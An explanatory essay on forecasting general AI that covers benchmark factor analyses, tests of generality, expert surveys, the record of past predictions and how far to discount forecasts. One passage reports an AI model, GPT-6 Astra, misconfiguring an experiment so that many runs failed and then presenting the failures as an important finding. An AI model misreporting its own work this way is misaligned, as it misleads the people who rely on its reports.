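Several groups have applied factor analysis to language models. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors, for comprehension, reasoning and predicting text. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a general factor in a much larger sample, and so did *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026).

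| Study | Models | Tests | Share explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | About 50% |

The percentages are not directly comparable because each study used different models and tests. But they all suggest that a model that does well on one test will probably do well on the others.

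The most serious objection is that this may reflect little more than the models' age and size. If you tested children between 5 and 15, spelling and running speed would rise together, because older children are better at both. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on different benchmarks, but warned that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the factor's share fell from 90 to 77 percent, so age explains some of the pattern but far from all of it.

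*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) makes the same objection about size. In its statistical model, size affects several abilities, and those abilities affect the scores. The dominant factor then disappeared, and the statistical model predicted scores on unfamiliar tests better than a method based on scaling laws did. This is a good reason not to call the factor "intelligence". It matters less to a forecaster, because if making models larger improves nearly everything, that generality is useful whatever one calls it.

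Another objection concerns the choice of tests. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most of human intelligence, and the *ADELE technical blog* argues that AI may need a different set. As a sign of the problem, it notes that Burnell found three factors while Ilić and Gignac found one. A factor also gives no information about abilities that none of the tests measure.

Krakauer argues that AI models are becoming more specialised. On four tests, the largest factor explained 92 percent of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 percent among those released after September 2024. This evidence is weak because the later group contained only four models. With so few, a factor could easily reach that size by chance even if the tests had nothing in common. Krakauer acknowledges that there is too little data to confirm a second factor.

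### One ability or many?

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common factor. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, and raising it improves everything. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because customers want models that can do many things and developers work on all of them at once.

In a deep world, rapid progress in mathematics would be a reason to expect rapid progress in law or accounting, whereas in a contingent world, progress in accounting would have to wait until somebody trained a model for it. Forecasters would struggle to tell from benchmark scores which world they are in, because the scores would look much the same in both.

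Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent explanation in a second, much smaller factor, which it calls "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models tended to do well as agents but relatively poorly at vision and advanced mathematics. This fits Anthropic's emphasis on programming and suggests that skill as an agent does not automatically carry over to mathematics. The factor was only borderline significant, so it might be noise. Newer models show a similar unevenness. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee reports that OpenAI's model set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering.

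A better way to separate the two explanations would be to give models an unusual test that no developer had prepared for. If general ability is deep, models with high overall scores should do well on the first attempt.

### Three tests of generality in late 2026

ARC-AGI-3 comes fairly close to such a test. It is a set of simple games without instructions, and the player has to discover what the controls do and how to win. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve all the games, while the leading AI models scored below 1 percent. The models' high scores on other benchmarks had not carried over to these games, which is evidence against a single deep ability.

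Six months later, the foundation found that GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent on the standard set-up and 99.9 percent with a particularly powerful harness (a set of tools for the model to use), according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI reported that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79 percent on the standard set-up, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

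These scores show that AI can now learn many unfamiliar games, but it is less clear how adaptable the models are by themselves. The 37-point gap between Astra's two scores depends on tools that people provided. A test of adaptability also gradually starts to measure practice once it is widely known. Developers had six months to train their models on similar games, and outsiders do not know how much of this training they did.

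*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) took the opposite approach and looked for easy questions that AI gets wrong. One question is how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues started with questions that some AI model had failed and grouped each with close variants they wrote. They kept a group only if at least three out of four people had answered its original question correctly and a further check had found no serious flaws. This left 136 groups of four questions.

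The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. To pass a whole group, however, a model had to answer each of its four questions correctly four times, or 16 times in all. The top five passed 85.8 percent of the groups on average. If a model that is right 97 percent of the time made its mistakes at random, it would pass only

0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61

or 61 percent. The models' errors were therefore concentrated in certain questions, which they tended to get wrong repeatedly. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these than with questions about text.

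Individual people answered the original version of each question correctly 90.8 percent of the time, less often than the best models did on a single try. Kelly and colleagues did not ask anyone to repeat a question, so nobody knows how often people would be right on all 16 tries. The test therefore shows that AI has particular weaknesses in vision, not that it is worse than people at easy questions overall.

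Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, which is messier than either benchmark. In October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results as they would a colleague's. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Every result would have needed revision if an employee had submitted it.

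The models did better at clearly defined work, such as programming, than at work that called for judgement. In one experiment, Astra set the limit on the length of the tested models' answers too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. But Epoch AI had already dropped one task, making basic charts, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt.

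*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Again, none met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models worked at a contractor's level when analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable 5.2. The two are roughly tied on Epoch AI's general index, so anyone who relied on the common factor would have expected them to be about equally useful.

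The test covers only one small organisation, whose staff have unusually strong views about what makes a good chart. Still, its results match the experience of the business professor Ethan Mollick. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He thinks simple errors no longer explain the gaps in its abilities, which makes the gaps harder to describe. They may also be harder to forecast, because forecasters cannot extrapolate a trend without measurements.

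### Why do dates for general AI differ so much?

Respondents to Grace's 2023 survey gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. The survey asked other respondents about full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. They gave an even chance of that by 2116, 69 years later.

Sarma and colleagues explain part of the 69-year gap by saying that full automation requires machines to be deployed as well as capable. But respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption in both cases. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should also be able to do every occupation. Most of the gap must therefore come from how people react to the wording. "Every occupation" may bring to mind surgeons and plumbers, while "every task" sounds like a list that machines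 are already working through.

Since the 2022 survey, the forecast dates had moved 13 years earlier for high-level machine intelligence and 48 years earlier for full automation. The exact dates mean very little if one year's news can shift them this much.

The Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel a more precise definition in April and May 2026. AGI meant a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The comparison is with how people performed in 2025, and running the system may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047. (A footnote in the institute's summary describes the bar differently, as beating the top human performance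 on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.)

Even these dates need careful reading. The institute asked for the chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then for the year, assuming that this happens. The median expert gave it an 80 percent chance. The chance of it happening by 2050 is therefore roughly

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

or 40 percent. For an overall chance of 50 percent, one needs the year by which the second answer reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5 percent. The experts' answer was 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065, so that year is about 2057. This is only approximate, because it combines the medians of two separate questions.

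### What would prove the forecasters wrong?

Several well-known people expect general AI much sooner. Shane Legg of DeepMind uses the term "Minimal AGI" for a system that can do the kinds of mental tasks people can typically do. On 25 November 2026, according to Digg, he gave a provisional 65 percent chance that such a system would exist before 2028. *The Free Press Journal* reported in October 2026 that Legg's co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years. Hassabis uses AGI to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it can derive general relativity.

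The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November 2026, he said he now expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The researcher Ege Erdil was more sceptical in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published later that month. Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that self-improvement would make AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

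| Forecaster | Date | What would count against the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | 65% chance before 2028 | At the end of 2027, AI still fails at mental tasks that most people can do |
| Hassabis | Late 2028 to late 2029 | By the end of 2029, AI still lacks some human cognitive ability, such as devising a theory like Einstein's |
| Patel | Best AI researchers by about 2028; every field by 2030 | At the end of 2030, the best experts in some field are still clearly better than AI |
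| Erdil | 20% chance before 2029; full automation in 2040 | AI surpasses every human expert by the end of 2028, or many jobs still need people long after 2040 |
| Expert panel | 2050, if most panelists ever agree | Most panelists agree well before 2039 that AGI exists, or they still do not in 2100 |

Only Patel's and Hassabis's forecasts could fail outright on a known date. Legg and Erdil gave probabilities, so a single outcome can only improve or worsen their scores. If there is no Minimal AGI by 2028, Legg's Brier score will be 0.65² ≈ 0.42, which is poor but doesn't prove that his 65 percent estimate was unreasonable. Forecasts with earlier dates can also be tested sooner. If AI falls short in 2030, Patel will have been wrong, but the panel's median date will still be 20 years away.

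Legg and the panel could both be right, because a system could do what most people can do in 2027 and still fall short of a top professional in many occupations until 2050. Patel and the panel disagree much more directly. If AI matches the best experts in every field by 2030, it will probably meet the panel's standard of performance about 20 years before the median expert expects, and only its price or availability could cause a delay. Sarma and colleagues likewise find that large disagreements remain after people agree on definitions, even among colleagues with similar training and the same data.

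Forecasts about particular tasks could provide evidence sooner. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, predicted when AI would be able to do parts of his own work, allowing for two rounds of comments from his colleagues. He gave AI a 10 percent chance of being able to build an interactive website for a complex economic model by the end of 2026, and a 50 percent chance by late 2027. He gave it a 5 percent chance of being able to analyse data and write a publishable article about it by the end of 2026, and a 50 percent chance by about the end of 2028. Patel's dates will look more plausible if AI can do both tasks by the middle of 2027. If it still cannot do either in 2030, Patel will have been wrong about at least one field.

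## Do the failures of the 1960s give reason to discount today's forecasts?

Many people distrust forecasts of general AI because researchers have made them since the 1950s and it still has not arrived. These skeptics make three assumptions, each only partly true: that experts have kept saying general AI was near, that these forecasts failed, and that today's forecasters are likely to fail in the same way.

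### The collection of 95 predictions

The best-known study of the record is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). It used 257 predictions about AI that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had collected from literature published since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI at about human level.

Stuart Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint if someone gave a range, and the named year if someone gave it a 50 percent chance. He made no adjustment when the predicted machine was somewhat above or below human level. He also had to judge whether a phrase like "during this century" meant a range or a deadline.

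Predictions often differed by 50 years, but 34 of the 95 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Sceptics explain it by saying that a date 20 years away makes a researcher's work sound important, but nobody can check it soon. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for a rival theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

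They also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but this finding came from a misread spreadsheet. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016) explains that the column they apparently took to mean "expert" recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction. As a result, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec counted as experts in some rows and non-experts in others, and Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article about Shakey, counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

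Armstrong then compared four groups of people. The first two columns of figures below show the results, and the median dates come from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
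| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups are small, but they clearly differ. The original finding has outlived its correction, and Sarma and colleagues still quoted it in 2026.

The predictions do cluster, but that does not prove them wrong. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives a median date of 2030 for Armstrong and Sotala's data, so at least half of the predicted dates have not yet arrived.

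It is also unclear whether the forecasters of the 1960s were typical. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* finds that predictions from before and after 2000 look alike, which fits the joke that AI is always 20 years away. But all six predictions from before 1980 expected a shorter wait than the overall median of 30 years. If the early forecasters had been no more optimistic than the rest, the chance of this would have been

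0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016

or less than 2 percent. The people who published forecasts in the 1960s were therefore probably unusually optimistic, even compared with later forecasters. The 1972 survey of computer scientists does not show the same optimism.

### How many separate failures?

Muehlhauser examined an edited version of the same collection, containing 65 forecasts. Three groups made about 70 percent of them: the earliest AI scientists (5 forecasts), futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s (18) and people the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed (23).

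The people who compiled the collection worked for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). One of its founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was among the 1990s futurists, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on a website the institute had created. A search that started among machine-learning researchers might have found quite different forecasts.

The collection also has only three forecasts made between 1971 and 1992. The compilers may have missed some, but histories of the field also describe researchers as wary of such predictions after the early 1970s. It is therefore misleading to say experts have promised general AI in every decade.

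Most AI papers in the 1960s gave no forecast of general AI. Claude Shannon wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines becoming smarter than people was "a long way in the future". The best-known failed forecasts came from a few people who knew one another's work and expected too much from the same methods.

The number of independent failures matters a great deal. Suppose you know nothing about how often experts are right when they say general AI is near. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, estimates the chance that the next forecast will be right as

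(s + 1) / (n + 2)

where n is the number of past forecasts and s is the number that came true. With no record at all, the answer is 1/2. One failure lowers it to 1/3 and two lower it to 1/4, while 15 independent failures would lower it to 1/17, or about 6 percent.

The early forecasts shared so many assumptions that their 15 failures are better counted as one or two. Counted that way, they support lowering an even chance that a forecast is right to between a quarter and a third. This substantial discount applies only if you know nothing about the forecast except that an expert made it.

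### What has changed since the 1960s

In recent years, forecasters have underestimated AI's capabilities more often than they have overestimated them, especially in mathematics. Hypermind's 2021 forecasts were too low, and discounting them because of the failures of the 1960s would have made them even less accurate.

Today's forecasters also have measurements. Simon and Newell had a handful of programs and no common test to compare them, so they could not have drawn a trend line for general problem-solving. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that predictions from explicit models tend to be better than those from expert judgement alone. They had volunteers check predictions by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who relied heavily on trends in computing. The predictions were surprisingly good, although Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate.

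Psychologists have found that experts judge best when they quickly learn whether they were right. Minsky had to wait a generation to check his 1967 forecast, while someone who predicts a benchmark score may be able to check it within months. But nobody has had such feedback on forecasts of general AI, because it has not arrived. Sarma and colleagues warn that a good record on short, precise questions may not carry over to forecasts of general AI.

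The answer depends largely on what kind of work remains. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", progress that comes from effort and money, from "insight", which requires an unexpected idea. Grind is fairly predictable. To illustrate insight, they asked how anyone could estimate when mathematicians would prove the Riemann hypothesis. djbinder reports that Levent Alpöge proved it in November 2026 with the help of Anthropic's models, so grind may sometimes produce insight. If more computing power and training are enough for general AI, the failures of the 1960s are a poor guide, because the early researchers lacked both the computers and the methods. But if it needs an idea that nobody has had yet, today's forecasters are in much the same position as Simon.

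Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. Sarma and colleagues point out that the semiconductor industry used Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular rate, as a shared schedule. Companies now spend enormous sums on computing because they expect better AI, and the spending makes better AI more likely. Low expectations can also make progress less likely, as when disappointment with machine translation ended most American funding for it.

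### Reasons to keep some of the discount

Better measurements help only if they measure the right thing. Developers have strong reasons to raise their scores, and Sarma and colleagues give examples of what can result. Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 in a public ranking that differed substantially from the version it released. OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know this. Neither case proves that the underlying progress was not real, but both make scores harder to trust. Even a score obtained honestly may leave out abilities that general AI needs, as Epoch AI found when it gave models its own staff's work.

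People who expect AI soon have more reason to join the field and to write about it, so those who make public forecasts are not a random sample. In a rough comparison in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, surveys gave dates up to 23 years later than public statements by similar people. AI Impacts' median dates for AGI researchers and other AI researchers are 18 years apart.

These gaps show how far the most vocal forecasters are from their colleagues, but not who is right. If general AI arrives around 2033, the enthusiasts will have been the better forecasters. Ordinary AI researchers, after all, predicted that AI would solve open problems in mathematics decades later than it did.

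Company leaders also have money at stake. The AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) argues that companies constantly present AGI as close because this is central to their pitch to investors. Their forecasts may still be right, but the commercial interest is a good reason to ask for evidence beyond the speaker's authority.

Finally, a run of underestimates can end. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, warns that the "no change" rule does well only until a rare event happens. Trends in AI have the same problem. Suppose that a trend has a 10 percent chance of breaking each year. The chance that it lasts five years is

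0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

so most of the time, people who ignored the risk will have the better five-year record.

A break in the trend is quite possible. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that, sometime between 2026 and 2032, developers will have used all the high-quality public text written by people. They may be able to replace it with AI-generated text or more reinforcement learning. Trends can also break upwards, as several did in 2024, so the possibility of a break is more a reason to widen the forecast ranges than to move the dates later.

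### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should "stop training radiologists now". He drew this conclusion about the profession from a forecast about what AI could do. According to Sina's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026), he expected deep learning to do better than radiologists within five or ten years.

The forecast about capability was too optimistic, but it was right about the direction of progress. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) reports that AI systems can now detect abnormalities, measure tumours and prioritise urgent scans. Some also write preliminary interpretations or suggest diagnoses. Whether this counts as "better than radiologists" depends on the task, and no system has replaced them across the full range of scans.

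Hinton's conclusion about the profession was clearly wrong for the following decade. Dans (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton Could Perhaps Be Right About AI… but Wrong About Radiologists*, puts growth in demand for radiologists at 26 percent and says that nearly all of them use AI daily. Their average pay in the United States reached $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*). Hinton has since admitted he was wrong about the jobs (Bolt, 2026, *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*).

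Some of the evidence people cite against Hinton is about radiologic technologists, who operate the scanners, but his forecast was about radiologists, the doctors who interpret the images. For example, Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer technologists than one would expect for its size.

If Dans is right that nearly all radiologists use AI, slow adoption cannot be the main reason they kept their jobs. Hinton forecast progress on one task, interpreting scans, and treated it as the whole occupation. Radiologists also advise other doctors, decide which scans a patient needs, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Wu adds that people can safely hand over a task only if they understand it well enough to notice the machine's mistakes. Faster interpretation can also lead hospitals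 to order more scans.

Hinton's advice was riskier than his technical forecast because radiologists take years to train. An American doctor who began specialist training in 2016 would have qualified around 2021 and might work until the 2050s. AI may yet greatly reduce the number of radiologists during that doctor's career. But a hospital system that had followed his advice would have been short of radiologists for years.

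### Do institutions set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue more generally for separating capability from its effects. They expect AI to transform society, but think the pace will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast capability improves. They criticise the view, which they attribute to many AI chief executives, that superintelligence will simply remove such obstacles.

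Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as one of their examples, according to *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (Neely, 2026). AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether people can redesign the trials, rather than concluding that the benefits must wait, so their forecast depends partly on what institutions choose to do.

Other researchers expect very capable AI to overcome many of these obstacles itself, for example by adapting to each organisation that uses it. This is plausible for office software but less so for a clinical trial that must follow patients for five years. The evidence so far is mixed. AI companies' revenue has grown faster than forecasters expected, which shows that customers can adopt AI quickly when they want to. But customers may pay for AI without benefiting from it. In a 2025 trial by METR that Sarma and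 colleagues describe, experienced programmers worked 19 percent more slowly with AI tools, while believing that the tools had made them 20 percent faster. Those tools are now old, but the trial still shows that users' impressions can be unreliable.

The view of Kapoor and colleagues therefore gives a reason to discount forecasts that jump from a new capability to its effects on society, but not forecasts of capability itself. Nardo expects politics, the economy and culture to increasingly influence how AI develops. If so, a good record of predicting benchmark results will become less useful.

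### How large should the discount be?

The right discount depends on the forecast. The sizes below are rough judgements.

| Forecast | Reason for caution | Reasonable adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score in a year or two | Trends can break in either direction | A wider range, but no later date |
| General AI soon, on an expert's word alone | The failures of the 1960s | Lower an even chance to between a quarter and a third |
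| General AI soon, from measured trends | The tests may leave out something essential | A moderate reduction |
| A company leader's date | Selection and commercial interest | Allow up to three times as long, as Todd suggests for short forecasts |
| AI companies' revenue | Little, since recent forecasts were too low | None |
| The end of an occupation | A job contains many tasks, and institutions change slowly | Allow at least another decade |

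For a forecast of general AI from measured trends, one can estimate the reduction directly. Suppose that a trend implies a 60 percent chance of general AI by 2035. You think there is a 30 percent chance that the tests leave out something essential, and in that case you would give general AI only a 10 percent chance by 2035. Your overall estimate should be

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45

or 45 percent. Someone who trusts the tests less will end up with a lower figure, but has to say what the tests leave out, which other people can then check.

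Applying every discount separately would be a mistake. The optimism that leads people to join the field and publish early dates probably also contributed to the failures of the 1960s, so a forecaster who discounts today's forecasts for both partly corrects for the same error twice.
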